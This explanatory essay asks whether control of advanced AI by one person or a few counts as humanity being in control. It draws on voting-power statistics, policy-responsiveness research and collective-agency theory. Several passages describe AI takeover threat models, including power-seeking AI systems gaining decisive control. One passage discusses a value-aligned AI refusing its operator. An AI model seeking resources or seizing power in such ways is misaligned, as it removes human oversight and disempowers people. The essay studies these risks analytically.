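# Whether control by some humans counts as control by humanity, and what that implies about concentration of power

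## What does it mean to say that humanity is in control?

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say that humanity must stay in control of it, or of the future more generally. They fear that AI systems will surpass people at the tasks by which people run the world, and then stop answering to them. Researchers and governments call this "loss of control". The phrase contrasts people with machines but doesn't specify which people should be in control. This matters because an AI that obeys people might obey only a handful of them. Whether control by that handful would count as control by humanity is partly a question about AI and partly a much older question about what it takes for a group to control anything and when some of its members may act for the rest.

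Suppose someone builds a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. It is also an *obedient AI*, meaning that it reliably does what its operator intends, whatever the operator's values are. Its only operator uses it to run every army, factory and court on Earth, and nobody else can switch it off. Everyone else is healthy and has enough to eat. They can vote, strike or revolt, but the outcome is still whatever she had decided. Is humanity in control in this case?

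People could agree about every event in the story and still disagree about whether humanity is in control, because they mean different things by "humanity". One person might say yes because a human being makes all the decisions and the machine makes none, while another might say no because some eight billion people have no say.

Official definitions of loss of control do not cover this world, in which one person alone controls the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system that one person firmly controls does not fit that description. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the phrase "outside of human control", which does not apply either, because the operator is human. The European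 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but the operator can still do all three. These definitions serve a sensible purpose, which is to identify AI systems that people no longer control.

### Who, over what, and how securely

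To control something is to be able to bring about the outcome you choose, and to change it later, within some range of matters. A driver controls a car's speed and direction, but not the traffic, and only as long as the brakes work. Every claim about control therefore depends on who is in control, what they control, and how securely they control it. People often leave these details out because the context makes them clear, but context doesn't help much with "humanity is in control". "Humanity" might mean every person, most people, institutions that act for everone, or somebody human as opposed to a machine. In the operator's world, humanity is in control if the word means somebody human, but not if it means every person.

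It also matters what people control and how secure that control is. The operator's subjects may decide what to cook and whom to marry, but only while she lets them. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* makes security part of its definition of extreme concentration, which requires AI to enable one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The operator meets that last condition, but a president with a huge majority and an election in four years doesn't. So the operator's world, which the loss-of-control definitions don't count as a loss of control, is an extreme risk by Stead and Hobbs's definition.

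### Power over people and power to do things

Political theorists mostly discuss control as "power", a word they have used in at least two senses. One is *power over*, the ability to make others do what they would not choose. The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power in this sense as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Because it is a probability, this kind of power comes in degrees, and a ruler whose orders would probably fail against opposition has little of it, whatever their title.

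*Power to* is the ability to get things done, whether or not anyone opposes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces this idea to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as the present means to some future good, and to Hannah Arendt, who described power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". Some theorists treat *power over* as one kind of *power to*, the capacity to impose one's will. Others think the two ideas are too different to combine.

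The distinction helps to explain why the opening case prompts conflicting judgments. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that one person's power to do things needn't come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer can do more with the wealth she gains, and her patients can do more too. Illegitimate power over people is different, because someone is always subject to it. The operator's superintelligence might cure every disease and let her subjects do more in their daily lives than any earlier generation could, while she holds power over all of them. Their health and comfort are not evidence that they have kept control of anything beyond those daily lives. The power they have lost most completely is the kind Arendt describes, which people have by acting together.

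Weber thought that ruling a considerable number of people normally takes a staff, and that staff obey out of habit, affection, material interest or ideals, usually together with a belief that the ruler is legitimate. He allowed that one person could conceivably command others without a staff, but he treated this as uncommon. An obedient AI could take the staff's place, so its operator could rule many people without needing human staff to obey.

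### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales uses the two ideas of power to sort the ways AI systems might disempower people, that is, take away control they had before.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the players, but with their consent and for their good, so the coach does not dominate them. An AI system would dominate people if it ran their country's army and economy and could put them to work on its own projects whenever that suited it. Bales leaves open what makes power illegitimate. One plausible factor is whether the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it. On a view Bales takes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, having this ability is enough for domination, even if the holder never uses it.

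*Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to build a decent life. AI systems could incapacitate people without giving them orders, for example by taking so much land and energy that people could no longer feed or house themselves.

*Disenfranchisement* is the loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Bales imagines AI systems that leave humans most of the Earth and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The humans might live well but would have no say in nearly everything that happens.

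If the operator takes the place of the AI systems, she dominates everyone else even if she is kind, because nothing would stop her from being cruel. She needn't incapacitate anybody. Whether she disenfranchises humanity is less clear. Bales writes that AI systems in charge would shut out influence by democratic consultation, and would equally shut out "the dictatorial whims of a single human". This treats dictatorship as one way humanity might still have influence, which implies that humanity keeps its influence in the operator's world. But Bales also writes that humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over civilisation's shape, and nearly every human in the operator's world lacks it entirely. If "to the extent" refers to how many humans have influence, humanity is almost entirely disenfranchised in her world; if it refers to how much influence lies with humans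 in total, humanity is not. The paper doesn't need to choose between these readings, because it is about AI systems that seize power for themselves and sets aside at the start the case of people who use AI to seize power from other people.

### Control over AI and control over what people care about

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the writing on loss of control never explains what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Whoever is in control must also be able to revise the goals, notice what is going on, decide and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and helpers who are not working at cross-purposes.

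The definition separates two kinds of control that most discussions conflate. One is control over AI systems, meaning the ability to constrain what they do. The other is control over the things people want from life, such as a reliable food supply, friendships or courts that work. People can lose the second kind without any AI gaining control of anything. For example, fake evidence made with AI could overwhelm the courts and stop them from doing their job. Chin and colleagues also think that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling the AI.

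The operator's world shows a third way in which control over AI can differ from control over society. Human control over the AI is perfect there, but almost every human has lost control over the shape of the society they live in. Chin and colleagues' framework allows for this. They insist that control is relative, so one group can have it while another in the same situation has lost it, and that one always has to ask whose control is at issue and at what level.

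The definition is very broad. Missing a train counts as a loss of control, as does a government's defeat in an election, so saying that people have lost control conveys little without adding what they lost control over and how recoverable the loss is. The framework also counts the inability to set goals in some domain as a partial loss of control. This is a fair reply to the worry that subjects who learn to want only what the operator permits would count as in control, since they set attainable goals and reach them. Subjects who have stopped forming political aims have lost control over politics, even if they are content.

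### Takeover by AI and takeover by people

An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems seize decisive power that no human group can take back. Bales sets out, without endorsing, the usual argument for taking this possibility seriously. In this argument, some AI systems will choose their actions to promote a goal, and they will tend to seek money, resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. Unless their makers have worked out how to give them goals that include respect for human welfare, the systems will use what they gain for something else. Bales thinks the case for the most radical outcomes is speculative.

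In a *human takeover*, one person or a small group uses AI to seize power of that kind. The operator's world is the result of a successful human takeover, and it is the most extreme form of *concentration of power*. Concentration of power is a shift of control towards fewer people, and it becomes extreme when most people can no longer contest or reverse it.

An obedient AI won't seize power for itself as long as it stays obedient, but it is the tool a would-be ruler needs. The alternative is a *value-aligned AI*, which acts on good values of its own and may refuse its operator. *Beren's Essay on Obedience and Alignment* describes such a system as happy to help people within the limits of its principles, and says the field began mostly with this ideal rather than with obedience. A value-aligned superintelligence might have turned the operator down. But a comment on the essay points out that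 if people later decide the values they gave the AI were poor and can no longer replace them, those values are locked in, and nobody, including the operator, can change the outcome.

*Alignment*, the technical work of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, doesn't settle whose aims those should be. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* lists concentration of power among the challenges that remain even if alignment is solved.

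### Humans as one party

The word "humanity" matters most in the "second species" argument, as Ngo (2020) calls it in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a broad range of tasks as people do.) The argument is that humans control the world more than any other species does because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems will eventually be better than humans at the tasks by which humans keep that control. If the systems don't want to obey, humanity may end up as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defends a version with four claims. Without a concerted effort at prevention, he holds, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict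 with human ones, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that such AIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and a conclusion, "That's scary," but adds that the logic is far from airtight. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists some objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to dominate them. Calculators are better than any human at arithmetic but have no power over people. And humans may owe their position less to individual intelligence than to their ability to communicate and to store knowledge in culture and artifacts.

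If the point about culture is right, the "humanity" that overpowered the other animals was particular groups of organised people, not a species acting as one. A gorilla may lose its forest to a logging company while other humans are campaigning to save it. Which humans won may matter a great deal to the humans, even though it makes no difference to the gorilla.

None of this weakens the argument as a warning. If AI systems take all the power, every human being loses it, so humanity has lost control in any sense of the word. But it doesn't follow that humanity is in control as long as AI has not taken over. That conclusion needs a further premise, that control by any human is control by humanity, which the second species argument does not support. The argument treats humans as one party because their differences don't matter when they face a common rival, but those differences matter again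 when there is no rival. Chin and colleagues think that humanity can hold control, but they admit that humanity has "no defined locus of authority".

So we need an argument about who must have control for humanity to be in control. That argument depends partly on how much control any single person has now, since that determines what the people ruled by the operator would have lost. It also depends on whether some people, or even one person, can represent all of humanity. Even if they can't, it may still matter that a ruler is human when the alternative is a ruler that isn't.

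## How much control does one person have over the future?

Suppose humanity decided its future by a world vote, in which all 8.2 billion people cast equal yes-or-no votes and the majority won. No small group would be in charge, but each person would have only one vote among billions, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to control over anything. If it doesn't, the operator who rules the world through an obedient superintelligence may have taken less from her subjects than it first seemed.

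### One vote in a world vote

A voter is *pivotal* if her vote changes the result, given how everyone else voted. With three voters, she is pivotal when the other two disagree. With any odd number N, she is pivotal when the other N − 1 split evenly. (Even numbers only add the nuisance of a rule for ties.)

In the simplest model, everyone votes by tossing a fair coin. The other N − 1 voters can then vote in 2^(N−1) equally likely ways, and the number of ways that produce an even split is the number of ways to choose half of them. So the chance of being pivotal is

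C(N−1, (N−1)/2) / 2^(N−1) ≈ √(2/(πN)),

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials. For three voters the exact chance is 1/2, and for five it is 3/8. By 101 voters the exact figure (0.0796) and the approximation (0.0794) are nearly the same. For 8.2 billion voters the chance is about 0.0000088, or one in 113,000.

That chance is surprisingly high because it falls only with the square root of N, so a hundred times as many voters make it ten times smaller. It falls this slowly because votes cast like coin tosses nearly cancel out. The winning side would typically lead by about 90,000 votes out of 8.2 billion, so practically every world vote would be extremely close.

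Real opinion leans one way or the other, and even a slight lean makes an even split almost impossible. Suppose each voter independently has a 51 percent chance of voting yes. The chance of an even split is then multiplied by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^((N−1)/2), which is 0.9996 multiplied by itself about 4.1 billion times. Written as a decimal, that factor has roughly 712,000 zeros after the decimal point. It is so small because the expected lead for yes is 164 million votes, and chance typically moves that lead by only about 90,000.

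Neither figure is a believable estimate for a real vote. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, tested the coin-toss model against election results. With a million voters, it predicts margins of around a tenth of a percentage point, but real margins are usually far wider. It also predicts that margins shrink with the square root of the number of voters, but in state votes for US president from 1960 to 2000, margins were hardly narrower in states with more voters. They argue that a biased coin is no better, because it still predicts far too little variation around the expected result.

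Both models assume that we know exactly how opinion leans and are unsure only about the tosses, but in practice we are unsure about the lean too. A better estimate is the probability density that a forecaster puts on a tie, divided by the number of voters. If every yes share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the chance of being pivotal is exactly 1/N, or one in 8.2 billion. If the forecaster expects a close vote, with a bell curve centred on 50 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance is about one in a billion.

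Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, made an estimate of this kind a week before the 2008 US presidential election. Presidential candidates win by collecting states' electoral votes, so one vote decides the election only if the winner needs the voter's state and the vote there is tied. They multiplied the probability that the state would be needed by the probability of a tie there if it was. They put the chance of deciding the election at one in 60 million for the average American voter and about one in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Modeling the roughly 130 million votes as coin tosses would have given one in 14,000.

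People with the same legal right to vote in a presidential election have very different chances of deciding it, depending on where they live. Gelman (2016) reported the same calculation just before the 2016 election, using a forecasting model by Pierre-Antoine Kremp. New Hampshire had a 4 percent chance of being critical and, if it was, a one in 40,000 chance of a tie, so a voter there had a one in a million chance of deciding the election. In the safest states, the chance was one in a billion or less.

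Some readers objected that one vote would never decide a presidential election, because recounts and courts would settle any result that close. Gelman replied that one vote can trigger the recount or the lawsuit. Gelman also thinks voting can be rational because even a tiny chance of a large benefit to the whole country has value. Suppose one candidate would leave each of 300 million people $100 better off. A one in 60 million chance of bringing that about is worth $500 to the country, which is a decent return on an hour's effort. I would say this gives a voter some influence over the outcome, but nowhere near control of it.

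### Do governments do what ordinary people want?

Besides voting, people influence governments by joining organisations, giving money and complaining to their representatives. Politicians who want to keep their jobs also try to guess what voters will punish. So it makes sense to compare what people want with what governments do.

The best-known attempt to measure citizens' influence on policy is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded which way organised interest groups leaned and whether the change happened within four years. Each of the three groups' preferences predicted policy on its own.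 When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for the affluent and for interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". Several journalists took the study to mean that America was an oligarchy.

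People with middle and high incomes mostly want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group policy follows. Across the questions, the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, checked how badly this overlap could mislead by generating artificial data in which each group's true influence was known. When the true coefficient for average citizens was 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it at essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. The problem went away when Bashir made the groups' preferences less alike.

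Bashir also found that, in the raw outcomes, changes favoured by at least 80 percent of middle-income people happened 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for changes favoured by at least 80 percent of the affluent. When the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. The full model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so it left out most of what determines American policy.

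Peter Enns, another political scientist, has argued against the finding for more than a decade. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), he showed that even when the middle and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle. This can happen because the two groups tend to rank policies similarly even when one group supports them more strongly. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* (2015) that this kind of representation isn't enough, and that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that this comparison used 5.1 percent of the data, and that closing the gap would have changed about 20 policy outcomes in over two decades.

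I think both of them have a point, because they are arguing about different things. Twenty outcomes is not many if the question is whether middle-income Americans got roughly the policies they wanted. But whether they had control depends on why they got them. Someone whose wishes come true only because a more powerful person shares them has no more control than a person who wants the sun to rise, and will find that out when the more powerful person's wishes change.

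The newest criticism concerns the evidence for that kind of dependence. To separate the groups, Gilens looked at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step created the result. It leaves two sets of policies, those the affluent supported more than the poor did and those they supported less. Within each set, policies with more support are more likely to become law. But the first set passes more often overall, and policies with high support among the poor come disproportionately from the second. Merging the sets therefore hides the link between support among the poor and a policy's chance of passing, an example of Simpson's paradox.

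A reader's comment on a blog post about the paper gives a simple example of how looking only at disagreements can mislead. Suppose politicians give the rich and the poor equal weight. One bill has the support of 70 percent of the rich and 30 percent of the poor, and another has the reverse, so both have the same chance of passing. Someone who looked only at these two bills would see that support among the poor made no difference and might conclude that politicians ignored the poor, but the same reasoning would suggest that they ignored the rich too.

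Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, asks Enns how much this changes. Policies that the affluent prefer more than others do are still more likely to become law, and Gelman suspects that this is roughly what people meant when they said that the rich rule. Enns replies that politicians can't plausibly be tracking the gap between income groups' opinions, so something else must explain the pattern. Enns seems to me to have the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether ordinary people have any influence. Enns finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after allowing for interest groups, and cites several other studies, including Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), that find similar responsiveness to different income groups.

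This doesn't establish that influence is equal. Enns says the Gilens data can't settle that question, and that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. The data also include hardly anyone most people would call powerful. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which is what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Billionaires may have far more influence, including over which proposals get far enough for pollsters to ask about them.

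But even the most favourable reading is about the influence of large groups. If tens of millions of middle-income people come to want something, the government becomes more likely to do it, but none of them could have caused or prevented that alone.

### When a single person does matter

Some people have more effect on the future than a voter in Wyoming, but how much more is hard to measure. Countries often change leaders when things are going badly, and things might have improved anyway. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They left out assassinations because a crisis might prompt one.

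They found 57 usable leaders' deaths between 1945 and 2000 in data covering 130 countries, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death. Growth changed by more than those countries' normal ups and downs would explain. By their estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, which over ten years would leave a country about 16 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. When they shifted the dates of the deaths five or six years earlier as a check, the effect disappeared.

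The average change in economic growth after a leader's death was close to zero, because growth rose in some countries and fell in others. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and then grew by 2.4 percent a year. Jones and Olken warn that any single case could be a coincidence, and they base their argument on all the cases together.

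Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. The effect was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. Democratic leaders may still make a difference, since the sample is small and growth is only one of the things a leader can affect. But the result fits the idea that parties, legislatures and elections keep a country's fortunes from depending on one person.

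Affecting growth is also different from controlling it. Mao presumably did not intend to slow China's growth. Still, an autocrat can choose among policies that will affect hundreds of millions of people, and nobody else in the country can. The institutions that give each citizen a tiny amount of influence also prevent anyone from having as much as Mao did.

### How much power people think they have

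In May 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 2,170 adult US citizens how much power they have in the US (*Power of Groups*, 2026). Five percent said a lot, 17 percent some, 39 percent not much and 34 percent none at all. They saw "people like you" as slightly more powerful, with 9 percent saying such people have a lot of power and 23 percent saying none. By contrast, 75 percent said billionaires have a lot of political power.

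A poll like this is good evidence of how people feel, but it can't show that a third of Americans have no power. The sample came from an opt-in panel and was weighted by YouGov to resemble the adult citizen population, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The question doesn't specify power over what, so one person may have been thinking about Congress and another about their boss. A single poll also can't show whether people feel less powerful than they used to.

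The answers also don't match people's chances of deciding an election. Among Donald Trump's voters in 2024, 31 percent said they had a lot of power or some, compared with 22 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. Trump would still have won if any one of these voters had stayed home. People seem to feel more powerful when their side is in charge, which is reasonable if they care more about what the government does than about whether they personally caused it.

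People's beliefs about their power can also affect how much of it they have. Enns worries that telling people politicians ignore them will discourage them from taking part in politics. If enough people don't take part, politicians will have less reason to listen to them.

### Nobody has ever controlled their descendants

Beyond the next few years, even presidents and billionaires have little control over the future. The economist Robin Hanson asks whether people, before they started worrying about AI, expected to control their descendants' values or to win every conflict with them. Almost everyone expects later generations to be more powerful than we are and to care about different things, and almost nobody minds. Hanson concludes that we shouldn't hold AI systems, which are also our descendants in a sense, to a stricter standard.

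Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, agrees with Hanson and adds that later generations can hurt earlier ones in ordinary ways. Younger voters might cut spending on medical care for the old, or tax their savings. Barnett also expects humans to become a shrinking part of a world full of AIs. He thinks this would put humans at great risk but might not be very bad morally, because humans aren't the only beings who matter.

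I'll leave aside whether AI systems are our descendants in the relevant sense. Hanson is right about the history, and it rules out one way of understanding human control. If humanity controls the future only when people alive at one time can decide what people will do 500 years later, then humanity has never controlled the future. People in 1526 had almost no control over us, and we don't usually think of this as a disaster for them.

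But each generation had some say over its own time and then lost control to the next generation, not to a ruler who kept it. The operator threatens to end this succession, because her subjects' children would have no more say than their parents. If her AI went on enforcing her wishes after her death, she might become the first person in history to control her descendants, and everyone else's. So Hanson's point may be a good reply to people who want to fix the values of the future in advance, but it is no comfort to her subjects.

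### What people control without being pivotal

Ordinary people still have control over some of their future. Most of what they care about from day to day is part of their own lives rather than national policy. Many people can choose their work, their friends, whether to marry and what to believe, and can change their minds later. How much of this control a person has varies greatly with money, health and country. But where people have it, it is control in the full sense, and they don't need to win a vote to use it.

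People can also refuse things and leave. A worker can quit, a customer can go to another shop, and a family can sometimes move abroad. These options can help even people who never use them, because an employer who knows that the staff could easily find other jobs has a reason to treat them all well.

People can also decide an outcome together even when none of them could have changed it alone. Imagine that the world vote ends 60 to 40 in favour of yes. Nobody was pivotal, since changing any one vote would have left the result the same, yet the yes voters together brought it about. Now imagine that yes wins by a single vote. Each of the roughly four billion people who voted yes was pivotal, because yes would have lost if any one of them had voted no. Pivotal power measures the difference one person makes when everyone else's behaviour stays the same, so it isn't a fixed quantity that voters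 divide between them.

The same is true outside elections. Nobody decides a country's birth rate or how its language changes. Both result entirely from what millions of people do, but that doesn't mean anyone controls them, individually or together. Drivers, for example, cause traffic jams that none of them wants.

### What an ordinary person would lose

If one American lost the right to vote and everyone else kept it, she would lose a one in 60 million chance of choosing the president. She might rightly feel insulted, but the government would behave almost exactly as before. If everyone lost the vote, she would also lose the benefit of other people's votes. If she gets a pension or clean water partly because politicians fear the voters who want them, she depends on those voters, and it hardly matters to her whether her own vote is decisive. A ruler whom nobody could remove would not have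 that reason to provide either one.

A person could keep her vote and still have no influence over the outcome. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx give the example of four voters who have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where a simple majority wins. Any two of the first three can outvote the rest, so the fourth voter's 2 votes never change the result. A ruler could let everyone else keep their votes but arrange the system so that those votes never change the result either.

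Her ability to refuse and leave would also be worth less. Emigrating helps only if the same ruler doesn't control the country she moves to, and quitting is a threat only to someone who needs her work. The operator doesn't need her work, or that of the soldiers and officials whose refusal has sometimes stopped rulers in the past.

If the ruler turned out to be another Mao, she and her neighbours could only wait. With ordinary autocrats, the length of a human life has at least limited the wait.

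## Can humanity as a whole control anything?

Most people in the operator's world have lost the small say they once had in how the future goes. What humanity has lost is less clear, because it may never have controlled anything. In *The human era is ending*, the political philosopher John Gray (2023) argues that there is "no species-wide agent" that could guide new technologies, only large numbers of people with conflicting values and purposes. He concludes that humanity therefore cannot take control of AI's development.

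Gray says commercial competition and rivalry between states push companies and armies to develop AI as fast as they can. No foreseeable global authority could stop even research that makes viruses deadlier. Gray sees climate change the same way, as something people started that now has its own momentum.

If this is right, the demand that humanity stay in control cannot be met. But the argument depends on both the claim that humanity is not an agent and the premise, which Gray leaves unstated, that only a single agent could control a technology.

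### What a group needs to be an agent

Some groups are agents. List (2021) gives corporations, courts and states as examples of organised collectives that can pursue goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known account of what makes a group an agent. On their account, the group needs goals that its members share as a group, beliefs about the world, and a procedure for keeping these consistent and acting on them. It doesn't need a mind separate from its members, and Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, denies that groups have any collective consciousness.

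A company can meet these conditions. It can aim to open a factory in Poland, believe that wages there are low, and send someone to buy the land. The pedestrians on a street and the people with even telephone numbers are two of Pettit's examples of groups that nobody has organised, and neither group can meet the conditions.

Humanity's size does not rule out its controlling things, since India and China each have more than a billion people and both function as states. People also share some goals. Nearly everyone, for example, would rather the species didn't die out. Chin and colleagues think humanity also has goals in a looser sense, which emerge as billions of people argue with, imitate and persuade one another. They add that the United Nations arguably acted for humanity when it set its development goals. But control includes being able to revise goals, and goals that merely emerge are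 hard for anyone to revise on purpose. To do so, humanity would need a procedure for combining people's views, and the most obvious one, a majority vote on each question, can fail even with three people.

### Three judges and two premises

Pettit takes the example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law makes the defendant liable if, and only if, the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant had a duty of care towards the victim. The judges disagree:

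| | Caused the injury? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that the defendant caused the injury, that there was a duty of care, and that the defendant is not liable, which contradicts the law that all three judges accept. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma* because any group that reasons together from shared premises can run into it.

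The court could count only the votes on liability, in which case the defendant goes free but the court has no coherent set of reasons to give. Or it could count the votes on the two premises and derive the verdict from them, in which case it finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. Pettit argues more generally that a group can't be sure of both following its members' views on every question and being rational.

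When a decision depends on three premises, a group that follows its majority vote on each premise can reach a decision that none of its members wants. Pettit imagines three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund safety equipment. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore wins by two votes to one, and the group would make the sacrifice although all three workers oppose it.

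Requiring unanimity would avoid the problem, but Pettit sets this aside because such a group could agree on very little. List and Pettit also proved that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, settle each question by the same rule using only the members' views on that question, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

The problem does not fade as the group grows. Suppose the whole world votes on halting some kind of AI, and everyone agrees that a halt makes sense if and only if the AI is dangerous and the halt would work. If 60 percent accept each premise, and people's opinions on one are independent of their opinions on the other, only 36 percent accept both. The world would then accept each premise by 60 to 40 but reject the halt by 64 to 36. On these assumptions, each premise needs about 71 percent support before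 the halt gets a majority, since 0.71 squared is about one half. Luck might prevent the contradiction in a group of three, but among eight billion people it would occur almost every time support for each premise was between 50 and 70 percent.

### Eight billion people without a constitution

Humanity might still be able to become an agent, since courts face the same dilemma and reach verdicts anyway. Courts have rules about which votes count and officials who carry out the result. Humanity has no such rules or officials, so there may be no fact about whether "humanity" wants the halt. Two honest pollsters could get opposite answers if one asked about the premises and the other about the halt, so whoever chose the question would determine the result.

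The problem also grows over time because, as Pettit points out, a group that votes on one issue after another will eventually face an issue that its earlier decisions have already settled. A court can treat its past rulings as binding, but nothing binds the world's population to what most people thought ten years ago.

A constitution would bring its own problems. If the three judges vote on the premises, Judge A can clear the defendant by pretending to doubt that the defendant caused the injury. Some philosophers take such manoeuvres as a reason to explain what groups do by what their members want, rather than treat groups as agents. Even if groups can be agents, a world government might not put people in control, because it could be an agent with firm control over AI and still decide against what most people wanted.

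### Who eradicated smallpox?

People often say that humanity eradicated smallpox, and this is probably the best example of something the species has done on purpose. In 1958 the Soviet Union's representative proposed a worldwide campaign to the World Health Assembly, where member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) vote on its policy. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes intense diplomacy around the plan, which passed by a majority.

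At first this committed nobody to much. Each country was responsible for its own vaccinations, while WHO trained staff, monitored vaccine production and gave technical help to governments that asked for it, according to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Intensifies Its Campaign to Eradicate Smallpox*. The Soviet delegate had promised eradication within five years, but 31 percent of the world's people still lived where smallpox was endemic in 1966, down from 59 percent in 1959, according to the history magazine Origins.

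In 1966 the Assembly voted on a more intensive programme. A similar campaign against malaria was failing in its twelfth year, and many people argued that eradicating any disease was technically impossible, according to the medical news site Healio (2013). WHO's Director-General opposed the plan. The plan needed 58 votes and got 60. No single government decided the result, because 59 votes would still have been enough, but any three of the 60 could have defeated the programme by voting no.

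Others could still have stopped smallpox eradication after the World Health Assembly voted for it. The Assembly couldn't vaccinate anyone in a country whose government refused, and a single country that kept the virus could have reinfected its neighbours. Donors could have let the programme run out of money, and they nearly did. WHO's regular budget for smallpox seldom exceeded $2.4 million a year in constant dollars, and donated vaccine was always short, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history. Healio puts the total cost at about $300 million, a third of it from international contributions. The last natural case occurred in October 1977.

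So Gray is right that no species-wide agent eradicated smallpox. WHO came closest to being one, since it had a goal, reports of outbreaks, and a voting rule for deciding what to do. Most people alive in 1966 had no part in the vote, and whether their governments had the authority to vote for them is a separate question. But "WHO did it" would be a worse description than "humanity did it", because WHO couldn't have succeeded without the governments and vaccinators of every country where the disease was endemic. Many agents who shared one narrow project eradicated smallpox together, with WHO coordinating them.

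### The ozone treaty

Control includes the ability to change the outcome later, which makes smallpox an imperfect example, because little was left to change once the disease was gone. The agreement that protects the ozone layer is a better test because governments included a way to revise their decisions.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a 1987 treaty, required its parties to cut their consumption of the main CFCs in stages to half the 1986 level. The final cut would happen unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption between them, decided otherwise. This rule helped those who wanted the cut, because only their opponents had to assemble such a large majority.

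Governments could also make the limits stricter, by a two-thirds vote if they couldn't reach consensus. Under the original treaty, the countries in that two-thirds also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so a few heavy users could block a change that nearly everyone else wanted. A later amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this condition with a requirement for a majority among developing countries and another among the rest. Either bloc could then stop a change, but the heaviest users lost their veto.

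*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the clause that makes decisions made in this way "binding on all Parties". They normally take effect six months after the official notice, even for a country that voted against a stricter limit. The parties have a rule about whose votes count and a commitment by the losers to accept the result, both of which humanity in general lacks.

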